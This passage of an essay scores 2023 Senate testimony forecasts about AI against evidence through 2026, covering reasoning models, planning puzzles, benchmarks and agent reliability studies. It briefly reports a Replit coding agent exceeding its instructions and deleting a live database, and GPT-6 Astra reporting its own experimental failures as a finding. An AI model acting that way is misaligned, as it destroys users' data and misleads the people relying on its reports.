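OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, two months before the November reports. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it had trained a comparable model, R1.

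DeepSeek started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with a set of tests. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the program graded them. Training then made the model more likely to produce the words of the successful solutions and less likely to produce those of the failed ones. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of examples.

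Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, and these differences (which DeepSeek also rescales) determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the problem contributes nothing to training. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve occasionally. It also requires a checker to score the attempts.

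Models trained this way learn to write long chains of reasoning, and often to check a step and go back if it fails. Writing out the steps gets around the limit on deliberation that Russell described to senators, because the network runs again for every new word and can use the words it has already written.

The extra computation is expensive. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that running o1-preview on a hundred block-stacking puzzles cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

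It is unclear how much this training creates new abilities and how much it helps a model use abilities it already had. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, allowing both to generate the same amount of text. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the ordinary models did about as well when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam.

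People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the 2025 exam was not harder. The 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data and helped the ordinary models. If so, reasoning models have their largest advantage on problems that were not in the training data.

### General progress to the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into a single Capabilities Index. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

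The index is good evidence against a general plateau, because it rose faster after April 2024. It is weaker evidence about why, since o1-preview came out five months after that date. Reasoning models therefore can't explain the start of the acceleration unless Epoch's estimated date is somewhat early. The index's points also have no natural unit, so a 15-point gain in 2025 may not have made models more useful by as much as the same gain did in 2023.

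The mathematics results are easier to interpret. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models wrote full proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Gemini's proofs, while OpenAI had former medalists mark its model's proofs.

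Neither gold-medal model was available to the public at the time. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, gave the same problems to models that were. The best scored about 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. The gold medals therefore show what the leading laboratories could do in July 2025, which was more than a ChatGPT user could expect.

These results are still very hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models cannot reason in "any" reasonable definition. Meeting one reasonable definition is enough to refute the claim, and producing a correct proof of an unfamiliar theorem seems to do so. His claim was an exaggeration with some truth in it when applied to the models of May 2024, but it was wrong as a forecast about the models of 2025. His broader prediction, that such models would never reason and plan "like humans", cannot be settled because he did not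 say how similar the reasoning would have to be.

ARC-AGI-2 initially gave the skeptics better support. Each puzzle in this test shows a few examples of colored grids changed by a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that leading models scored about 3 percent or less, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. An early version of o3 had scored about 76 percent on the original ARC-AGI in December 2024. The size of the drop suggested that progress on the original test had been narrow.

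That argument held for about seven months. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, confirmed a score of 54 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, which doesn't look like a plateau. Some of the gain probably came from developers working on this kind of puzzle once the test was famous, so it may overstate how much the models improved on unfamiliar problems in general.

### Stacking blocks in disguise

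Planning is a better test of the skeptics' view because they singled it out. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had long doubted that language models could plan, tested them with puzzles about stacking blocks with one hand. In one puzzle, the blue block is on the orange block, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

They then disguised the same puzzles with unrelated words. "Object b craves object c" replaces "the blue block is on the orange block", and the goal is for object c to crave object b. The prompt states exactly what each action requires and what it changes, so a solver can work out the answer without knowing the puzzle is about blocks. The solution takes four moves in either version.

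| Plain words | Disguised words |
|---|---|
| Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
| Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

o1-preview solved this puzzle in both versions. Its results on the full tests were more mixed.

| Test | Best ordinary model | o1-preview |
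|---|---|---|
| 600 puzzles in plain words | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same puzzles in disguised words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same puzzles with random strings for words | near zero | 37.3% |
| 110 longer puzzles in plain words | not given | 23.6% |

A solver that relied only on the rules would do equally well however the puzzles were worded. o1-preview's score fell by 45 percentage points when the puzzles were disguised, so much of its success depended on familiar language. But the ordinary models had lost nearly all their accuracy. GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain puzzles and at most 4 percent of the disguised ones, or 10 percent when the prompt explained how to translate the disguise back into blocks.

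The paper gives no human scores for the disguised puzzles. Many people would also make mistakes if they had to keep track of who had feasted and who had succumbed, so the size of the drop alone doesn't show that the model reasons differently from people.

The longer puzzles are stronger evidence against o1-preview's planning ability because they were written in plain words. They needed 20 to 40 moves, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. It also did badly on impossible puzzles. Out of 100, it identified 27 as impossible and gave a complete but invalid plan for 54. In one case, its explanation counted a goal as achieved because it had been true at some point during the plan.

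Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 standard puzzles in about a quarter of a second each, but someone has to write each puzzle in a formal language first.

These results make LeCun's testimony look accurate for its time. GPT-4 was the leading model when he told the committee that language models had limited abilities to reason, and it performed very poorly on the disguised puzzles. His description became outdated in mathematics about a year later. It held up longer in planning, though o1-preview was an early model and the test was 15 months old by the scoring date.

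### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a paper that many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. Marcus asked in his newsletter whether it was a knockout blow for language models.

The researchers used four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each size.

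On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest ones, both kinds of model scored close to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. Even with the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same difficulty.

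Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His best point concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had counted models as failing when no correct answer existed. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short by choice. Writing out the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, but when he asked several models for a short program that solves it, they nearly always succeeded.

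Lawsen's experiment was small, and he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The experiment also shows less than he suggests, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized. Still, it would be sensible for a person to write a program instead of listing 32,767 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models had already failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On towers of eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the full eight-disk answer takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000, so a lack of space can't explain the collapse.

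*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) revisits the tower and river puzzles and interprets the shorter chains of reasoning as a sign that the models implicitly recognized that they could not finish. That interpretation is compatible with a real weakness, since a model that gives up on a puzzle within its limits has still failed to solve it.

Small errors probably explain much of the pattern. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of finishing the 31 moves for five disks without a mistake. For eight disks the chance is 8 percent, and for ten it is about 1 in 29,000. The model would appear to collapse even though its skill at each move had not changed, so a sudden fall to zero is weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. Small errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake sooner with 12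 disks than with ten.

The study is good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure, which matters for agents that work through many steps. It provides little evidence about whether progress levelled off, because that requires comparing models over time. A later model that failed the same puzzles at 12 disks instead of eight would still have improved.

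### What 2026 adds

GPT-6 Astra raised the best score on Epoch's index to 167 in September 2026, about 12 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's score nine months earlier. Progress on this measure therefore continued at about the same rate as in 2025.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90 percent in 2026. Scores rose even more on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

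These two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. A model that gave a right answer to a faulty problem in 2025 may have received no credit. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of them without credit, its true score would have been about 47 percent. Even then, the errors would account for only part of the rise.

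A model's score can depend as much on the software around it as on the problems in the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that uses interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. Anyone who compares an old score from one setup with a new score from another will attribute some of the software's effect to the model.

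Despite these caveats, the claim that systems built on language models would soon stop improving had proved wrong by 31 December 2025, and the 2026 evidence weakens it further. The evidence partly supports the claim that larger training runs would no longer be enough by themselves. GPT-4.5 supports it, but that is only one product. The 2026 results can't settle the question because developers now combine larger models with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

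Marcus's spoken forecast of how the AI of 2023 would look in 20 years does better than either. The part about reasoning came true within about two years, while the improvements in planning and reliability are less complete. The forecast was not very daring, since Blumenthal had already said in his opening remarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that people would look back on GPT-4 "in a decade" as they do on the first cell phones.

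### Were reasoning models the missing idea?

Skeptics can answer most of this evidence by arguing that the progress of 2025 proves them right. They had said that larger language models would not be enough and that the field needed a new idea, and they can argue that reasoning models were that idea.

Some skeptics distinguished o1 from earlier language models early on. In a paper written within about a week of its release, Valmeekam and colleagues called it "fundamentally different in nature." They argued that earlier models were approximate retrievers, while o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) repeated the distinction a month later. OpenAI encouraged this reading by announcing that it was resetting its model counter to 1. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 is also consistent with it.

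But Valmeekam and colleagues were guessing when they suggested that o1 had a new architecture, and perhaps searched through possible chains of reasoning as AlphaGo searched through moves in Go. DeepSeek then got comparable results with R1, which it made by further training an ordinary language model, without any such search. R1 still produces text one token at a time, as GPT-4 did. Researchers had been prompting models to write out their steps since early 2022, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human ratings to train ChatGPT. The main change was large-scale training on problems whose answers could be checked automatically, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a new paradigm or an improvement on existing methods.

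The reply would be more convincing if skeptics had said in 2023 which future systems would count as language models. A narrow definition, covering only systems that learn from imitating text and answer immediately, would exclude reasoning models. But it would also exclude the GPT-4 that Marcus criticized before the Senate, because OpenAI had also trained it using reinforcement learning from human ratings. A definition that included GPT-4 but excluded o1 would have to distinguish between kinds of reinforcement learning, and neither Marcus nor LeCun drew that distinction for Congress.

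A skeptic in 2023 could have predicted that, by the end of 2025, no system would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a separate program for formal reasoning. The 2024 result would have favored the skeptic, because Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with systems that combined neural networks with formal proof software, and people had to translate the problems first. In 2025, models wrote their proofs in ordinary language from start to finish, which would have counted against the prediction. Without a specific test like this, almost any success could be credited to a new paradigm, so the "new paradigm" reply can't be resolved as a forecast, even if it fairly describes how the technology changed.

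Russell deserves some credit for his diagnosis, because he named a specific obstacle, the limit on deliberation, that reasoning models got past. LeCun can hardly claim that reasoning models support his view. He was still calling for "new architectures where machines can think in more abstract terms" in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), and reasoning models do much of their work in written words. Marcus had written in 2022 that trustworthy AI would need more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning. A model that writes and runs code to check its work partly fits that description, but a model that proves theorems in plain English doesn't.

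When Marcus told the senators about "basic paradigms that haven't been invented yet", he was talking about self-aware and self-improving AI. He did not say that reasoning or planning needed a new paradigm, so the remark doesn't settle the matter in his favor. He came closer to saying so when he asked Senator Kennedy for research funding for "AI that can reason about what it's doing". The request shows he thought something was missing in 2023, but he didn't describe it to the senators in enough detail to judge whether o1 supplied it.

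## Whether AI agents became reliable

An AI agent has to carry out a long series of steps, often on live websites or in somebody's files, whereas proofs and puzzles test a model on one problem at a time.

None of the 2023 witnesses forecast how reliable agents would become. The claim that agents would stay unreliable turns Marcus's remark about the systems of the time into a forecast he didn't make. The claim is worth testing, but he shouldn't get much credit or blame for the result.

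### How small errors add up

Small errors add up over an agent's work, as they do over a long puzzle. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A programmer who writes a faulty line usually notices when the program crashes, and fixes it. If an agent that errs on one step in 100 repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90 percent.

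| Share of errors the agent repairs | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent can only repair errors that it notices, and it can't undo some steps, such as sending an email.

The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is also doubtful. Suppose an agent gets every step right on 99 tasks but misreads the instructions for the hundredth and gets every step wrong. Its success rate on whole tasks is then 99 percent, the same as its accuracy per step.

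Real agents seem to fall somewhere between these cases. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result each time. Much of the failure therefore came from particular tasks being too hard for GPT-5 rather than from chance errors.

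### Auto-GPT and the agents of 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT at the end of March 2023. After a user gave it a goal, the program used GPT-4 to break the goal into smaller tasks, choose an action such as a web search, read the result and decide what to do next, without further instructions. Users soon reported that it got stuck in loops, lost track of what it had already done, and ran up bills without finishing.

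Formal tests later that year gave similar results. In November 2023 Mialon and colleagues published *GAIA*, which tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People answered 92 percent correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15 percent correctly, even with plugins the researchers chose by hand. Auto-GPT, running on GPT-4, answered about 14 percent of the easiest questions and almost none of the harder ones. On *WebArena*, which Zhou and colleagues built from working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14 percent of tasks and people completed 78 percent.

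These scores support Amodei's remark that such agents were not yet particularly effective. They also suggest that Marcus's alarm about Auto-GPT was early, although better models later ran in a similar loop.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much agents have improved since then. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50 percent. It is measured in human working time, and an agent may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

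In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

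In March 2026 METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even if Opus 4.5's estimate fell by the full 20 percent, its horizon would be more than four hours, about 70 times GPT-4's.

That ratio probably exaggerates the gain in skill. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the first tenfold gain after GPT-4 fell within this easier range.

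The figures at the top of the range are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take people eight hours or more. It relied on estimates for the others.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: every task is scored automatically, none involves other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters for reliability because an agent that can fail and try again has an easier job than one whose first error costs money.

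METR concedes much of this. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. It also compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would be faster. "Almost nothing" still seems too harsh. The tasks are artificial, but they are hard for people, and the gap between GPT-4's score of under four minutes and Opus 4.5's of several hours reflects a real difference.

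### Why 80 percent is so much harder than 50

On METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring four successes in five, instead of one in two, cut the length of task it could handle by a factor of nearly 11.

Compounding error explains only part of this gap. If an agent failed at a constant rate for each minute of human work, a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was far shorter. It failed more often on short tasks than such an agent would, and less often on long ones.

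Extending the same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 90 percent horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99 percent figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR does not report one because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 27-minute horizon is hard to estimate precisely if, as Fithian found, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI systems.

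The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks higher. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programmers, had an 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. But its 50 percent horizon, at under three hours, was shorter than Opus 4.5's.

In late 2025, an enthusiast could therefore accurately say that a model did nearly five hours of skilled work, while a skeptic could accurately say that the same model could not be trusted with half an hour. The required success rate matters less for measuring the pace of progress, because METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.

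### Doing the same task again

An 80 percent success rate could mean that an agent always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, or that it fails one time in five on each of them. A business can handle the first case by giving those tasks to a person, but random failures are harder to plan for.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures how reliably AI agents complete customer service tasks. An agent representing an airline or a shop talks to a simulated customer and must follow company rules while changing bookings or orders in a database. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The test also repeats each task and reports pass^k, which measures how often the agent succeeds on all k attempts.

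The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 percent of attempts. If one always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, its pass^8 is 60 percent. If the other has a 60 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or under 2 percent.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so faulty tasks probably caused some of the 2024 failures.

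Most tests of agents still report a single run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that some tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which gives an upper bound on what an agent can do. Companies that sell agents have a reason to prefer this higher figure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the most thorough attempt to separate consistency from accuracy. The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that passed the check for errors. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

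Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in five of five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. They averaged this score with measures of whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time, then combined the resulting consistency score with robustness and predictability into an overall score.

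Accuracy rose a great deal over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models were, however, noticeably better at matching their stated confidence to their results and at following the airline's rules.

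This is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency, but it doesn't show that agents still fail as often as they did in 2024. An agent that fails a task five times out of five also scores 1 for consistency. If a newer model solves that task three times out of five, the score falls to 0.04, although most users would prefer the newer model. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way because they wanted reliability to be independent of ability. They acknowledge that two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and that the results might have been different with other software around the models.

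### Freelance projects

Tests built from paid work come closer to measuring what an employer would want to know. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly through the website Upwork. The projects included product designs, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

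Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7 percent.

About 46 percent of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files, with some falling into more than one group. In one typical failure, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Poor quality mostly reflects a lack of skill, but anyone who opened the file would have noticed that it was corrupt or far too short. Errors compound when an agent can't check and fix its own work, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures to this inability.

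A test from the same autumn made AI look far more capable. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared work by models with work by professionals from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector.

The two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve documents, slides and spreadsheets, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. The freelance projects lean toward design, video and 3D work, where models are weak and where checking the result means looking at or listening to it. The 2.5 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents failed at ordinary office tasks in 2025. Even the freelance projects are better defined than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and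 Burnham, 2026) argues that progress on such tests should correlate with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could do a whole job.

By the scoring date, the best result for any released model was slightly higher, at 3.75 percent for Opus 4.5, according to Scale Labs' running table of scores, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

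An agent that often fails might still help someone who checks its work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 to test this. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, an editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

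The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on the tasks by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

The gap between what the programmers believed and the actual result is probably the most useful finding, because it casts doubt on the many surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. The slowdown itself is easy to overinterpret. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. They were also in charge throughout, so the trial tested AI assistance, not agents working alone.

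Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, and it described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were about 4 percent faster, which could easily be due to chance. METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers withheld the kinds of tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true gain was larger than the measured one. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

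### Longer tasks in 2026

METR's tasks soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite".

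The invented forecast used earlier to illustrate precision gave an 80 percent chance that no agent would have a 50 percent horizon of eight hours at the end of 2025. On METR's estimates, the forecast came true, since GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, and it earns a Brier score of 0.04. Within two months, the estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

Scores on the freelance projects also rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of them to a client's standard. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the figure as 16.1 percent in July.) Part of the increase came from a better setup. The test's developers had raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, and had given the agents better software. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, the developers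 had also added a second agent to criticize each piece as a demanding client would. This improved the results, as would be expected if the second agent caught some of the errors.

According to the same update, agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer, which doesn't fit the arithmetic of compounding error. Models finished some pieces of digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Compounding error therefore can't be the main reason agents failed at freelance work, and we can infer little about their performance on such work from a time horizon measured on software.

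Judgment is another weak point. Epoch AI, which compiled the index of general progress, tested the models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, which caused 22 percent of the runs to return no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An uncorrected error like this is especially damaging because a reader who saw only the conclusion would not suspect it.

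Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average low, so the 65 percent understates how much of Epoch's work the models could do. The next generation did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

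METR reached a similar view in November. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

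Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the gap between tests and real work is widening. He points to OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, where the 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. The data cover only four months at one company. People also tend to hand over harder work as a tool improves, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the tool were improving quickly. But real use includes the vague instructions and changing goals that METR's tasks leave out, so his evidence deserves more attention than another high benchmark score.

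Repeated success on narrower work has become fairly common. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. By that figure, it failed at least once on the other 37.5 percent, so its average on a single attempt must be between 62.5 and 92.5 percent.

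### Scoring the claim of unreliability

The complaint that agents are unreliable can mean that they fail often, that they aren't improving, or that they are too unreliable to be useful.

| Claim | 31 December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail often | borne out | no change, though they fail less |
| Agents do not improve | wrong | no change, but on firmer evidence |
| Agents are too unreliable to be useful | partly borne out | no change, but true of fewer tasks |

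The best agents of 2025 failed at nearly all the freelance projects. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time only on software tasks that take people about half an hour.

AI agents improved on almost every measure, and nobody told the committees that they would not. The best evidence against improvement is the Princeton finding that consistency barely changed, but consistency is only one part of reliability.

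Whether an unreliable agent is useful depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an agent's attempt takes 10. If the person has to start again whenever the agent fails, using the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 10/60 of the time, or about 17 percent. If checking takes 45 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 75 percent of the time. Automatic tests often make software quick to check, but a client has no such test for an architect's drawing. The tests may be why programmers adopted these tools so early.

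An agent's unreliability matters more when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The success rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as when a coding agent made by the company Replit exceeded its instructions and deleted a live database. A business might reasonably accept an agent that misfiles one invoice in ten but reject one that deletes its records once in ten thousand tasks.

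## Whether human-level AI and loss of control were distant

The timing of AGI and the timing of a loss of control are separate questions. The Replit agent that deleted a live database exceeded its instructions without being close to AGI, and a machine that matched people across most mental work might still do as it was told. Marcus addressed the first question in 2023, while Dally combined the two when he told senators that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence" was science fiction. People who combine them can explain away almost any evidence. If an agent breaks into a computer, a skeptic can reply that it wasn't AGI, and a pessimist can treat the break-in as a sign that AGI is near.

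### The remark about 50 years

Marcus may not have meant "maybe let's say it's 50 years" as a forecast. If he did, it is due in May 2073, and about 5 percent of that time had passed by 31 December 2025. Only the arrival of AGI could have counted against the forecast by then, and its absence is as consistent with AGI arriving in 2028 as in 2073, so the verdict is "not yet due".

The words around the remark support both readings. In the rush transcript that Miller published, Marcus mentions 50 years just after describing how people will look back on today's AI in 20 years, and the contrast suggests he expected AGI well after 2043. One listener took the remark as an estimate and described Marcus's timelines as "very long" in the post *brief notes on the senate hearing on ai oversight*.

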